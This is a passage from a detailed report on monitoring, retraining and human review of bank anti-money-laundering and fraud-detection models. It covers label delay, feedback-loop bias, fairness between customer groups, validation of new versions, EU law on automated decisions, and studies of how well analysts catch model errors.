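The explanation in the minutes was that most of the suspicious customers below the threshold would eventually rise above it. The employee who came up with this explanation admitted basing it on a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers had done so. According to the agreed facts, the true reason was that the tests kept finding suspicious activity that the bank didn't have the resources to investigate. FinCEN concluded that the caps had prevented the bank from filing many reports, and it also penalised a bank official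 personally.

These figures are not estimates of recall, because they cover only a narrow range just below the thresholds of a few rules, and the agreed facts do not include the number of cases in that range. They do show that a below-the-line test can work well as a measurement without leading to any change.

### Planting laundering patterns

A bank can also plant simulated cases of a type of laundering, vary their details, and measure how often the model detects them. The test transactions described earlier do not measure this detection rate.

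Specialists describe the pattern, such as cash deposits just under $10,000 followed by a payment abroad. A program then generates 100 variants with different amounts, intervals and numbers of accounts, and inserts them into copies of real customers' histories. The bank runs the model on these copies and counts the alerts. The model's developers should not see the variants beforehand, or they may adjust the model to pass the test.

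| Planted pattern | Variants | Variants with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Cash deposits just under $10,000, then a payment abroad | 100 | 96 |
| Many small transfers into one account, which sends the money on within a day | 100 | 71 |
| Payments through rented student accounts | 100 | 8 |

Without waiting for labels or investigating thousands of transactions, the bank learns that it has a serious gap in its coverage of student accounts. But the 58% average is not the model's recall, because nobody knows how common each pattern is among real launderers. If 90% of the bank's laundering cases followed the first pattern and 5% followed each of the other two, recall would be 90%. If 90% went through student accounts and 5% followed each of the other two patterns, recall would be 16%.

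Synthetic data extend this approach to a whole artificial bank, with invented customers and a known label for every transaction. Researchers can share such data without exposing anyone's account, and they can calculate recall exactly, but only for the artificial bank. Its customers' finances are usually tidier than those of real people, who forget bills, lend money to relatives and run small businesses from personal accounts, so a model may detect the planted crimes too easily. Neither method covers laundering schemes that its designers have not imagined.

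Some types of crime are so rare that even real alerts help little. For these, the Dutch Banking Association suggests counting the model's inputs that relate to each type and calculating how much they contribute to alert scores. If no input relates to a type of crime, the model will probably miss it. Having suitable inputs is much weaker evidence that the model will detect it, since the model may give them too little weight.

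In its review, HKMA also rebuilt banks' monitoring rules from their written specifications, ran them on the data and compared the alerts with those from the live systems. Most rules worked as the banks had intended. This method finds programming errors, but a rule designed to look for the wrong behaviour will still pass.

### Drift detectors that count errors

Once labels arrive, a bank can record whether the model was right in each case and feed these results to a program that signals when errors become more frequent. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent results and repeatedly divides it into an older and a newer part. If the average error of the two parts differs by more than chance would explain, it signals a change and drops the older part. EDDM (early drift detection method) measures the distance between consecutive errors and signals when that distance starts to shrink.

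Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* that researchers tested both on the assumption that labels arrive almost immediately. They demonstrated the effect of a delay with 100,000 artificial cases. The relationship between inputs and outcomes changed abruptly after 25,000, 50,000 and 75,000 cases. Their classifier combined ten models and replaced any whose errors caused ADWIN to signal a change. With immediate labels, most signals came right after the changes. When labels arrived 10,000 cases late, so did the signals. In the meantime, accuracy stayed below 50% for longer periods, which is worse than random guessing when two classes are equally common, as they were here.

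The experiment is small, and its result is unsurprising because a detector cannot react to errors it has not yet received. For the invented bank, a 60-day delay covers about two million transactions. Later work, such as PRODEM by Sethi and colleagues at Mastercard, tries to shorten the wait by predicting errors before the labels arrive. The survey describes a detector in which a second model learns to imitate the first, and a growing difference between them signals drift. This method needs no new labels, so it has the same limits as other label-free monitoring.

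Rare crimes cause another problem that the experiment did not include. Suppose a million transactions include 400 bad cases, and the monitoring model catches 300 of them and raises 1,700 false alarms. With the 100 cases it misses, it makes 1,800 errors. If it broke and stopped raising alerts, it would make only 400 errors, all missed cases. A detector that counted every error equally would show an improvement.

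The bank does not have labels for most transactions. A detector that receives only investigators' decisions on alerts can detect falling precision but not falling recall. For fraud, the bank can also monitor missed cases by giving a second detector the frauds that customers report.

Gomes and colleagues prefer detectors that notify a person over detectors that automatically replace the model. A replacement model has learned from only the few cases since the change, so it may be unstable. It may also treat small groups of customers unfairly, and nobody will have reviewed it.

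### Comparing errors between groups of customers

A model can have acceptable precision overall and still burden one group with most of the false alarms. The Dutch Banking Association describes comparing each group's share of alerts with its share of the customer base, and comparing false-alarm rates between groups. The invented bank groups its customers by place of birth and uses transactions instead of customers as the base.

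| | Customers born abroad | Other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| Alerts | 800 (0.40%) | 1,200 (0.15%) |
| Suspicious cases | 100 | 200 |
| False alarms | 700 (0.35%) | 1,000 (0.125%) |
| Precision | 12.5% | 16.7% |

Transactions by customers born abroad are 2.8 times as likely to set off a false alarm. This may be partly because these customers send more money abroad, which is a sign of risk in some kinds of laundering. But their alerts are also less often justified, and a gap in precision this large would arise by chance in only about one month in 100. This suggests the model overestimates their risk.

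The bank could raise the threshold for customers born abroad until precision was equal. If the 600 remaining alerts for this group still included all 100 suspicious cases, precision would be 16.7% for both groups. The false-alarm rate would still be 0.25% for this group and 0.125% for other customers, because investigators judge a larger share of this group's transactions suspicious. When that share differs between groups, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise both measures, so the bank has to choose one and justify the choice. Tax and colleagues also warn that fraudsters could exploit separate thresholds by faking some characteristics, for instance by using software to appear to be in another country, so that they are placed in whichever group the system treats more leniently.

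All of these figures depend on investigators' decisions. If investigators are too ready to suspect customers born abroad, some of the 100 cases they judged suspicious are really false alarms, and the comparison understates the problem. To check for this, the bank can have senior staff review a sample of the cases again with names and birthplaces removed. Comparing missed cases also requires below-the-line samples from each group, which roughly doubles the work.

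Account closures harm customers more than alerts do, but they are harder to check because the bank gets no further evidence about a customer who has left. Suppose the bank closes the accounts of 60 of its 20,000 customers born abroad and 80 of its 80,000 others. The closure rates are 0.3% and 0.1%, but they do not show how many closures were wrong. Senior staff therefore review 50 closures from each group without identifying details, and consider 15 of the first group and six of the second unjustified. Scaled up to all closures, that is about 18 wrongful closures among customers born abroad and ten among the others, so a customer born abroad is roughly seven times as likely to lose an account wrongly. Complaints would be a poor substitute for this review, since customers who do not know why the bank closed their account may not realise they have grounds to complain.

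Many firms do not have the data for such comparisons. A bank normally knows a customer's age and often her nationality from its identity checks, but not her ethnicity or religion. According to Tax and colleagues, online shops often do not collect data on race or sex. A firm can guess a customer's background from her surname or neighbourhood, but wrong guesses mix the groups and usually make real differences between them look smaller.

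EU data protection law generally forbids firms from processing sensitive data of this kind. The Dutch Banking Association notes that the new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, permits it where necessary for anti-money-laundering purposes and under strict safeguards. It seems less clear whether testing a model for fairness counts as such a purpose. If a bank knows which groups its customers belong to but has no labels, it can compare its alerts with national statistics, though these describe the whole population rather than the bank's customers.

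## Using investigators' decisions to update the model

Once a bank knows what errors its model makes, it can try to reduce them by training a new version on recent labels. Most of these labels are investigators' decisions on the model's own alerts. This creates a feedback loop in which the model selects cases, investigators label them, and the labels train the next model. The loop keeps the model up to date with the crimes it already detects. But investigators see every false alarm and hardly any missed cases, so their decisions mostly correct false alarms.

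### How the loop entrenches an error

Suppose restaurants and online shops each account for 20,000 of the invented bank's monthly transactions, and 100 transactions in each group are bad. The current model learned from reports generated by old cash rules, so it alerts on 400 restaurant transactions but no online shop transactions. Investigators correctly judge 60 of the 400 to be suspicious. The bank then builds a training set that labels every transaction clean unless an investigator called it suspicious.

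| | Restaurants | Online shops |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Truly bad | 100 (0.5%) | 100 (0.5%) |
| Alerts | 400 | 0 |
| Judged suspicious | 60 | 0 |
| Bad transactions labelled clean | 40 | 100 |
| Share of bad transactions in the training set | 0.3% | 0% |

The next model learns that online shops carry no risk, and again alerts only on restaurants. Another 20,000 online transactions enter the training data as "clean" each month, although nobody has reviewed any of them. Precision stays at 15%, so the bank's monthly report shows nothing wrong. If half of the launderers who use restaurants moved to online shops, precision would fall, but the shops' risk would still be zero in the training data.

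The Dutch Banking Association acknowledges that models trained on biased past data can create loops that make the bias worse. Such a loop can also form when a bank uses a model to close alerts from older rules. If the bank counts those closed alerts as clean, the next version of the model learns from the previous version's decisions as if investigators had made them.

This problem differs from label delay. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), if neither the model nor the true outcome affects which labels arrive and when, a performance estimate based on the labels received so far is only out of date. Selection bias appears when the model's decision or the outcome determines what the bank observes. At the invented bank, the model's decision determines whether anyone looks at an online shop, so waiting longer for labels would not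 help.

### Separate models for fast and slow labels

In fraud detection, customers partly break this loop by reporting some of the cases that the model missed. *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) describes a system designed around these reports. Each day, investigators phone cardholders to check the 100 riskiest transactions, which gives the bank 100 labels immediately. The other labels arrive seven days after the payment. The study assumes that customers have reported any fraud by then, and it counts all other transactions as genuine.

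The investigators' labels are recent and cover only transactions that the model had already scored as risky, and often about half of them are frauds. The delayed labels are at least a week old and cover every transaction, of which about 0.2% are frauds. If a bank pools the two sets, the investigators' labels have little influence on the model, because a week of investigations yields only 700 labels, while the 16 days of delayed labels used in the study cover about 2.6 million transactions.

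Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore trained one model on the last seven days of investigators' labels and another on the 16 days of delayed labels. They then averaged the two:

Combined score = (probability from the investigators' labels + probability from the delayed labels) ÷ 2

If the first model gives a payment a 90% probability of fraud and the second gives it 50%, the combined score is 70%. Each model was a random forest that averaged the results of 100 decision trees. For the delayed labels, each tree received all the frauds but only a random sample of the genuine payments, so that genuine payments would not swamp the frauds.

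The study used 21.8 million European card transactions from September 2013 to January 2014 and 7.6 million from late summer and autumn 2014. The table shows the average share of the 100 daily alerts that were frauds.

| Labels used for training | 2013–14 data | 2014 data |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' labels only | 60.9% | 59.6% |
| Delayed labels only | 54.0% | 54.9% |
| Both, pooled in one model | 56.3% | 55.9% |
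| Both, in separate models with averaged scores | 69.7% | 65.7% |

Investigators would have found more frauds with separate models than with the pooled model, about 13 more a day in the first dataset and 10 more in the second. In the first dataset, pooling was significantly worse than ignoring the delayed labels.

Separate models also performed better when the data changed suddenly. The researchers simulated this by joining months from different times of year. When September 2014 directly followed October 2013, the pooled model's average precision fell from 75.8% to 39.1%, while the separate models' fell from 78.8% to 59.4%.

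The same group's follow-up, *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017), used more than 75 million online card payments and confirmed the advantage of separate models. It also found that a model trained only on investigators' labels was by far the worst at ranking all transactions, although it did well among the riskiest. Such a model is trained on few ordinary payments, so it is unreliable on payments unlike those the previous model flagged.

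The follow-up also tried to correct the selection bias by giving each training case a weight:

Weight = overall probability of being checked ÷ probability that a case like this one is checked

If investigators check 1% of all transactions but 50% of those resembling a particular payment, that payment gets a weight of 0.02. Weighting payments this way made the alerts less precise. The researchers think this happened because the system picks cases that look like fraud, so the most likely frauds get the lowest weights. The correction worked when they instead drew the training cases at random from payments above €500. It could never work for the invented bank's online shops, because they are never checked and so have no labels to weight.

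Both studies replayed stored transactions and used the recorded label whenever a model raised an alert, so the simulated investigators always agreed with the record. The assumption that every label arrives within a week is also optimistic, although the follow-up repeated some tests with a 15-day delay. The method suits the invented bank's fraud model much better than its monitoring model, because nobody reports missed laundering. A model trained on delayed labels for laundering would therefore learn only from the absence of complaints.

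### Spending some checks on learning

Investigators could also check a few transactions to give the model useful information, even if those transactions don't look risky. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, using 12 million card transactions over 60 days and 100 checks a day. Their baseline used all 100 checks on the riskiest transactions. The alternatives used, for example, five of the checks on random transactions or on those the model was least certain about.

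None of these alternatives beat the baseline on precision by itself, and random checks did significantly worse. Precision rose by 5.84% when the researchers added 1,000 random transactions to the training data each day and labelled them genuine without checking them.

The method improves average performance because only about 0.2% of the transactions were frauds. On average, about two of each 1,000 presumed labels were wrong, and the other 998 were correct examples of ordinary payments. The same assumption caused harm in the example of the online shops because it does not protect a group of customers in which nobody ever finds the bad cases. In such a group, the few mislabeled cases are the only ones from which the model could have learned about crime. Precision peaked when the researchers added about 2% of each day's transactions with presumed labels, and fell when they added more.

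The result for random checks is also weaker evidence than it first appears. Five checks a day for 60 days make 300, and at a fraud rate of 0.2% they would find fewer than one fraud on average. The random checks replaced 5% of the most informative labels and found almost no new frauds. Carcillo and colleagues show that a small random sample lowers precision over two months, but the study was too short and the sample too small to show whether random checks eventually reveal a new kind of fraud.

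All three studies are old. The transactions in the Dal Pozzolo papers date from 2013 to 2015, and both fraud and the models have changed since, so a bank should not expect the same percentages today. The missing labels are still a problem, however. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) compares fraud models that learn from each labelled case as it arrives with models that learn from batches. It evaluates them mainly on the first score they give a transaction, because a fraud system can't keep rescoring a payment while it waits for the label. Whichever method is more accurate, batch learning is easier for a bank to validate, because a model that changes after every case has no fixed version to test.

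The 2026 framework combines late labels, labels withheld because the model rejected a case, and labels from random audits in one mathematical description. It also cites Parreira and Prati's tests on eleven datasets with seven delay lengths, in which measured performance fell as the delay grew.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to investigate some cases that the model would never select. Suppose the invented bank reserves 100 of its 2,000 monthly investigations for random transactions by online shops. If 0.5% of these shops' transactions are suspicious, the bank has a 39% chance of finding at least one in the first month and a 95% chance within six months. If these investigations replace the 100 lowest-scoring alerts, of which about one is suspicious, the bank gives up about one case a month to find one every two months on average. Each randomly selected transaction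 should count 200 times in training, because it represents 200 transactions by online shops.

Reviewing 100 transactions chosen at random from the full million would teach the model much less, because so few of them are bad. Sampling from customer groups with few past investigations is more efficient. The bank can find these groups by counting the investigations in each one. The same reviews can help to estimate recall, but a case used to train the model should not also be used to test it.

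In their 2017 paper, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues considered this kind of review unrealistic because they expected investigators to ignore requests to check payments that were probably genuine. It would help to mix the sampled cases with ordinary alerts and avoid penalizing investigators for finding little fraud in the sample. The bank still has to accept that some risky alerts will wait longer or go unread.

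Marking unexamined cases as unknown instead of clean takes no investigator time. The training data would then contain 60 suspicious cases among 400 examined restaurant transactions, and nothing about online shops. The model would no longer learn that the shops are safe, or learn whether they are risky. It would also lose most of its examples of ordinary behaviour, which Carcillo and colleagues found useful. A reasonable compromise is to presume a limited number of transactions clean, taken only from groups where random reviews have found few bad cases.

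Double-labelling, in which two investigators independently decide the same alerts, instead addresses the quality of the labels that the bank does have. Double-labelling 100 alerts a month adds 5% to the workload. Suppose each investigator judges 15 of the 100 suspicious, but they agree on only 11. They agree on 92 of the 100 alerts overall, but each has closed four of the 15 cases that the other considered suspicious. A third person can decide the disputed cases, or the bank can leave them out of the training data. If the investigators share a prejudice against importers, however, they will agree and the error will remain.

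Recording why an investigator closed an alert also helps. At one minute each, recording reasons for 1,700 closures a month takes about 28 hours. An alert closed because the customer produced an invoice is a good example of lawful behaviour, but the bank should not train on an alert closed for lack of information as if it were one too. Recorded reasons also let the bank correct old labels. If the police warn about rented student accounts, the bank can find and reopen the alerts that investigators closed because the account was long-standing and had no history of problems. Busy investigators may choose the first reason on the list, so someone needs to check a sample.

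Almost any bank can afford to record reasons and mark cases as unknown. But of these remedies, only reviewing sampled cases produces information about customers the model does not flag.

### Industry practice in the Netherlands

The Dutch Banking Association describes a feedback loop that involves more than exchanging alerts and labels. It wants data scientists, analysts, compliance staff, crime specialists and senior managers to take part. Analysts receive each alert with an explanation of why the model raised it. They return their decision and can comment on whether the explanation was clear and relevant. Experienced analysts re-check a sample of decisions, and the bank uses the results to measure the model's performance and periodically retrain it.

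The association also recommends using sources outside the team that handles alerts, such as customer complaints, incident reports, supervisors' reviews and publications by the national financial intelligence unit. They are especially valuable because they do not depend on which cases the model selected. When one of these sources reveals a new criminal method, the association suggests starting with a targeted rule, a simple scorecard or a model that looks for unusual behaviour. At the invented bank, a rule could raise alerts on online shops that refund most of their sales to different cards. Investigators' decisions on those alerts would give the bank its first labels for online shops, and a later version of the model could learn from them.

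This is the banks' own account of good practice. It gives no figures on how often they retrain their models or how many more crimes the retrained models detect. Retraining on recent alerts, as the association recommends, would continue the bias against restaurants unless the bank added labels from other sources.

### Deciding what to change

When a drift alarm goes off or precision falls, the bank should consider updating the model, but retraining is often not the right response. The bank should first rule out faults in the data and the labels, then make the smallest change that solves the problem.

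| Finding | Change |
|---|---|
| The model ranks transactions well, but the bank wants to accept more or less risk | Move the threshold |
| The model ranks transactions well, but its probabilities are too high or too low | Recalibrate the probabilities |
| The model ranks a known type of crime too low, and the bank has enough labelled examples | Retrain on recent data |
| The model has no input that could reveal the crime | Redevelop the model |

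Prior shift is a typical reason to recalibrate. Suppose bad cases become half as common but look the same as before. A transaction that the model rates at 15% has odds of 15 to 85, or 0.176. Halving the odds gives 0.088, or a probability of about 8%. Recalibration does not change the order of the transactions, so the top 2,000 stay the same. But if the bank raises an alert whenever the probability exceeds a fixed level, recalibration will reduce the number of alerts.

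Retraining needs more evidence than a temporary rule does. If the bank knows of only eight payments through rented student accounts, a new model may learn the peculiarities of those few customers, so a rule is safer until investigators have labelled more cases. If the only difference from ordinary students' transfers is that several accounts share one phone, retraining will not help until the developers add the device as an input.

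The Dutch Banking Association distinguishes a scheduled refresh, for example once a year, from retraining after a trigger such as drift. It reserves redevelopment for when retraining fails or when the law, the technology or criminal methods change fundamentally. Some banks use a separate small model for each type of crime so that they can rebuild one without changing the others, but separate models can miss combinations of behaviour that are suspicious only together.

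### Testing the new version

Suppose the invented bank retrains its model on data from January to June and uses July's data to choose the settings. It saves the August and September data for the final test, which it runs once those months' labels have matured. Splitting the data by date is safer than splitting it randomly, which could put transactions from the same laundering scheme in both the training and the test data. The Dutch Banking Association also suggests dividing the test data into shorter periods to see whether performance is already declining.

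This test favours the old model because that model selected the cases that investigators labelled. In September, each model raises 2,000 alerts, and 1,500 of these are on the same transactions, of which 270 are suspicious. The old model's other 500 alerts include 30 suspicious cases, so its precision is 300/2,000, or 15%. Nobody has investigated the new model's other 500. If the bank counts them as clean, the new model's precision would appear to be only 270/2,000, or 13.5%.

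The bank therefore has investigators review a random 100 of the 500. They judge 12 suspicious, which implies about 60 among the 500, with a 95% interval of 32 to 100. The new model probably finds about 330 cases in total, a precision of 16.5%. Even at the low end of the interval, it gains 32 cases, slightly more than the 30 it loses. The bank still has to check which types of crime those 30 involve.

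Next, the bank runs the new model in shadow, which means it scores live transactions while the old model continues to raise the alerts. This shows how many alerts investigators would face and whether the new model works with the live data feeds, where a field that was complete in the stored data may arrive too late to use. Each month, investigators review a sample of the alerts that only the new model would raise, mixed with the ordinary ones.

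In a full parallel run, investigators would review the alerts of both models, which here means 2,500 cases a month instead of 2,000. The Dutch Banking Association does not consider a parallel run necessary by default. It wants everyone involved to agree beforehand on what evidence will suffice, so that the two systems do not run side by side longer than needed. This is a sensible way to limit costs, but a bank cannot tell from stored data what investigators would find in the new model's extra alerts. A bank that skips the parallel run should therefore at least investigate a sample of them.

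### Approving it and keeping a way back

The invented bank sets the conditions for approval before anyone sees the results. The new version must find at least as many suspicious cases as the current one with no more than 2,000 alerts. It must not stop detecting a large share of any one type of crime or widen the gap in false alarms between customer groups. The model risk team decides whether to approve it, because the developers want to see their work in use. The team records the training period, the definition of a label, the threshold and the test results so that a later validator can reproduce the model.

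For the first three months, the old model keeps running in shadow. If the new model breaches a firm limit, the bank can switch back the same day. This works only if the bank has kept the old model and its software, thresholds and data feeds, and has rehearsed the switch. A developer who removes an input the new model doesn't use may disable the old one without noticing.

After switching back to the old model, the bank needs a lookback on the transactions that the faulty version handled. It should also mark the labels from that period so that the next training set does not automatically include them. If the bank had replaced the old model because launderers learned to evade it, it needs a temporary rule to catch that evasion while the old model is back in use.

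### Why automatic retraining is risky

Some of these steps could run without people, with a program retraining the fraud model every night and putting the new version into use by morning. Waiting longer to update the model can hurt its performance. In the 2017 study by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, a hypothetical model with correct labels for the most recent week outperformed one whose labels were a week older.

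But a criminal can exploit a system that learns from unexamined payments. Suppose a gang sets up an online shop and charges $3 to each of 5,000 stolen cards. Few cardholders notice such a small sum within a week. If the bank counts unreported payments as genuine after seven days, the nightly update adds thousands of payments to this shop labelled as genuine, and the model learns to rate the shop as low risk. The gang then charges $900 to each card. Ordinary reporting delays can do similar harm. If only 40% of fraud reports arrive within 14 days, a seven-day limit puts at least 60% of the missed frauds into the training data as genuine.

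Labelling errors can spread in the same way. Suppose a team with a backlog closes 200 alerts on importers, including 30 suspicious ones, without reading them. The retrained model gives importers lower scores and raises fewer alerts on them. Investigators then have fewer chances to notice the mistake, and precision may look normal because the remaining alerts are the most obvious ones.

The Dutch Banking Association considers full automation of updates "rarely practical", because labels arrive late and automatic retraining cannot guarantee that the model still covers every type of crime. Nightly updates would bring little benefit to the invented bank's monitoring model, since investigators often take weeks to decide a case. Yearly retraining, with extra updates when needed, gives people time to check the labels and the result.

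The fraud model benefits more from fast updates, so the bank could let it retrain automatically within limits. A new version would go live without a person's approval only if it still detected a fixed set of confirmed frauds and changed the number of alerts by less than, say, 5%. The program should compare each version with the last one a person approved, not just with the previous night's. If alerts fell by 1% every night, no single update would breach the limit, but after 30 nights the bank would have lost about a quarter of them.

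## Why people stay in the decision, and whether they catch errors

Banks have people approve retrained models and decide individual cases because they expect people to notice what software gets wrong. At the invented bank, an investigator decides each of the 2,000 monthly alerts before the bank files a report or closes an account. This is called having a human in the loop. The fraud model refuses payments by itself, while a supervisor, called a human on the loop, watches the refusal rate and can switch the model off. Both arrangements cost money, and they reduce errors only if the people catch them.

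### The reasons practitioners give

Someone has to answer for a wrong decision, and software cannot. Leo RegTech, which builds compliance tools, makes this argument in FinTech Global's *AI can spot AML risk, but it can’t take the fall* (AML is anti-money laundering). It wants a qualified person to make the final decision on customers' risk ratings and suspicious activity reports. Accountability is a good reason to name a responsible person, but that person need not read every alert. A finance director likewise relies on controls when she signs accounts she did not add up herself.

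RelyComply, another vendor, argues in FinTech Global's *The human factor shaping the future of AI-driven AML* that supervisors increasingly expect a bank to show how its system reached an output and how human judgement shaped the final decision. It also mentions the EU AI Act's documentation duties for high-risk systems, but these mostly do not apply to fraud detection or transaction monitoring.

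An investigator can also find out facts that are not in the data. She can phone the importer, ask for an invoice and learn that the new supplier replaced one that went bankrupt. Leo RegTech gives the true ownership of companies and the sources of customers' wealth as examples of questions that need several steps and a lot of judgement. This is probably the best reason to keep people in laundering cases, but it holds only if they have time to ask, because an investigator who reads only the fields the model has already scored adds little context.

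People may also recognise a new scheme before any model has learned it, for instance from a customer's complaint. Investigators who only read alerts are less likely to discover one. If the model gives rented student accounts low scores, these investigators will never see them.

RelyComply also expects staff to correct the system's mistakes, which can improve later versions of the model. This works only if reviewers disagree with the system when it is wrong and mostly accept its output when it is right.

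Vendors have commercial reasons to recommend human review. It reassures buyers nervous about handing decisions to software, and it leaves responsibility for errors with the buyer's staff. Banks have mixed interests, since investigators are expensive but give them something to show regulators. The vendors' arguments for review may still be sound, but they offer little evidence for them. Leo RegTech cites a Stanford study in which legal research tools gave false information 17% to 33% of the time, but it gives no figure for how many such errors a reviewer would catch.

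### What European law requires

EU law requires human intervention in some decisions about customers, but not in every alert. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in principle prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, according to *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a guide by the lawyer Thomas Helbing. Closing a customer's account probably has such an effect, but declining a single card payment may not.

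Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises. In the first two cases, the firm must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision, according to the wording quoted in *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, a commentary on a court ruling. The law firm Baker McKenzie adds that firms must tell people about such decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

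*When is a decision automated?* identifies the word "solely" as the basis of the GDPR's protection. A firm cannot escape the rule by having an employee click "approve" on everything. In their guidance, the EU's data protection authorities call for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. In the OQ case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A bank that refuses customers mainly because of a vendor's fraud score might therefore fall under Article 22 even if an employee signs the refusal.

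From 10 July 2027, the European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation (2024/1624) adds a more specific rule for most of the firms it covers. Article 76(5) lets them make decisions through automated processes or with AI, on three conditions. The systems may use only data obtained through customer due diligence, the checks firms must make on their customers. The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a report of suspicion. There must also be "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that decisions are accurate and appropriate when they start, refuse or continue a customer relationship, carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or increase or reduce the checks on a customer.

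Closing a transaction monitoring alert is not on that list. If the invented bank had EU customers, it would need meaningful human intervention before it closed the importer's account over suspicious payments, but Article 76(5) would not by itself require a person to read every alert. Whether the article covers sanctions matches is less clear. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) cites it as relevant to clearing matches automatically. That seems right when a match determines whether the bank accepts a new customer, but more doubtful when it only delays an existing customer's payment.

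Article 76 does not define "meaningful" or require a bank to measure whether the intervention improves its decisions. Article 77 will make measurement easier by requiring firms to keep a record of each assessment of a possible suspicion for five years, including the information they considered, whether or not they filed a report. An auditor can then check years later whether an investigator had good grounds for closing a case.

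### What the surveys measure

Surveys record how widely practitioners use AI and what they think of it, but vendors were involved in three of the four cited here. SAS's *Anti-money laundering pros find expanding uses for AI but adoption remains slow* summarises a 2025 survey by SAS, which sells monitoring software, with the consultancy KPMG and ACAMS, a membership organisation for anti-money-laundering specialists. FF News' *Artificial Intelligence Alone Not the ‘Silver Bullet’* (2025) covers a survey by LSEG Risk Intelligence, which sells due diligence services. The software company konaAI was a partner in Compliance Week's *AI & Compliance Survey* (2026). The Bank of England ran the fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority.

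| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS, KPMG and ACAMS | 850 ACAMS members worldwide | Use of AI or machine learning against money laundering | 18% in production, 18% piloting, 25% planning to within 12 to 18 months, 40% no plans |
| LSEG, reported by FF News | Risk and compliance officers worldwide; number not stated | Who should carry out enhanced due diligence, the deeper checks on high-risk customers | 58% mostly or fully people, 42% mostly or fully AI |
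| Compliance Week and konaAI | 193 compliance, ethics, risk and audit leaders, about 30% of them in financial services | Trust in the output of AI tools | 42% trust it, 48% neutral |
| Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority | 118 UK financial firms | How far AI systems make decisions automatically | 55% of uses involve some automated decision-making, 2% are fully autonomous |

These questions can't measure whether human review reduces errors. The LSEG respondents gave an opinion about who should do the work, and some may have been thinking of their own jobs. In the Compliance Week survey, 49% said AI had made decisions "better and faster". That answer combines two claims, and a team can easily see that it works faster without knowing whether its decisions have improved.

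The Bank of England's 2% is easy to misread because it counts uses of AI, not decisions. A fraud model that refuses thousands of payments a day counts the same as a chatbot that answers a few staff questions. The figure is also two years old, although the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still uses the survey to estimate adoption. *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that by February 2026, industry participants were telling the Bank that the human-in-the-loop model was breaking down as firms moved generative and agentic systems into core processes.

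A survey can also make distrust of AI look stronger than it is. Chartis Research's *AI in Financial Crime and Compliance* (2025), which has a link to the monitoring vendor Hawk on its cover, surveyed 125 banking institutions. It reports that 84% ranked difficulty interpreting or trusting AI output among their top five technical barriers. But the question offered only seven barriers, so if everyone had picked five at random, each barrier would have been in the top five for about 71% of respondents.

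### Experiments with investigators and fraud analysts

To find out whether people catch errors, researchers have to give them cases with known answers. In *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI-Driven AML Systems*, Diaz, Alsadoon and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature and concluded that few studies examine how anti-money-laundering staff work with AI or regain trust in it after an error. Their case studies are second-hand and need to be read with care. For example, the paper blames Commonwealth Bank's missing cash reports on analysts who trusted the system too much, but the cause was the missing transaction code.

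In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six experienced investigators from a global fintech company scored AI-drafted suspicious activity reports at 70% for completeness and 61% for time saved. These ratings suggest that the drafts were useful, but they do not measure how many false statements the investigators would have missed. False statements may be harder to notice in a draft that reads well.

*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) compares people and language models as investment advisers. People endorsed 13% to 14% of high-risk, fraudulent investments, and the models almost none. When investors pressed for a favourable answer, people held back warnings in 16% to 26% of high-risk cases, and the models hardly ever did. The models also endorsed fewer low-risk investments (44.1%, compared with 78.3% for people), so some of their advantage may come from general caution.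 The experiment covers advice to investors, not the review of a model's output, but investigators can face similar pressure, for example from a manager who does not want to lose a valuable customer.

The fraud-detection company Feedzai ran the two most relevant experiments, the second with Carnegie Mellon University. Both used the same three professional fraud analysts and real purchases from an online retailer. The retailer's model automatically approves low-risk purchases and refuses high-risk ones. The analysts decide those in between, where the model is least certain.

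*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested the analysts on 200 purchases without the model's score, 200 with the score, and 900 with the score and an explanation. Each explanation listed the six inputs that had influenced the score most, according to one of three standard methods (LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter). The researchers chose the purchases so that half were fraudulent.

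In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues made the task more realistic. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15%, let analysts escalate difficult cases to a senior colleague, and used 500 purchases for each version of the display. They also tested two kinds of useless explanation, one listing random inputs and the other listing irrelevant details such as the last two digits of an internet address.

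| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Frauds caught, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Frauds caught, 2022 | Average time, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79 seconds |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51 seconds |
| Data, score and a standard explanation | 56.5–59.7% | 25.6–31.1% | 80.9–83.2% | 38.4–40.5% | 58–67 seconds |
| Data, score and a useless explanation | not tested | not tested | 81.2–82.7% | 29.9–38.7% | 56–62 seconds |

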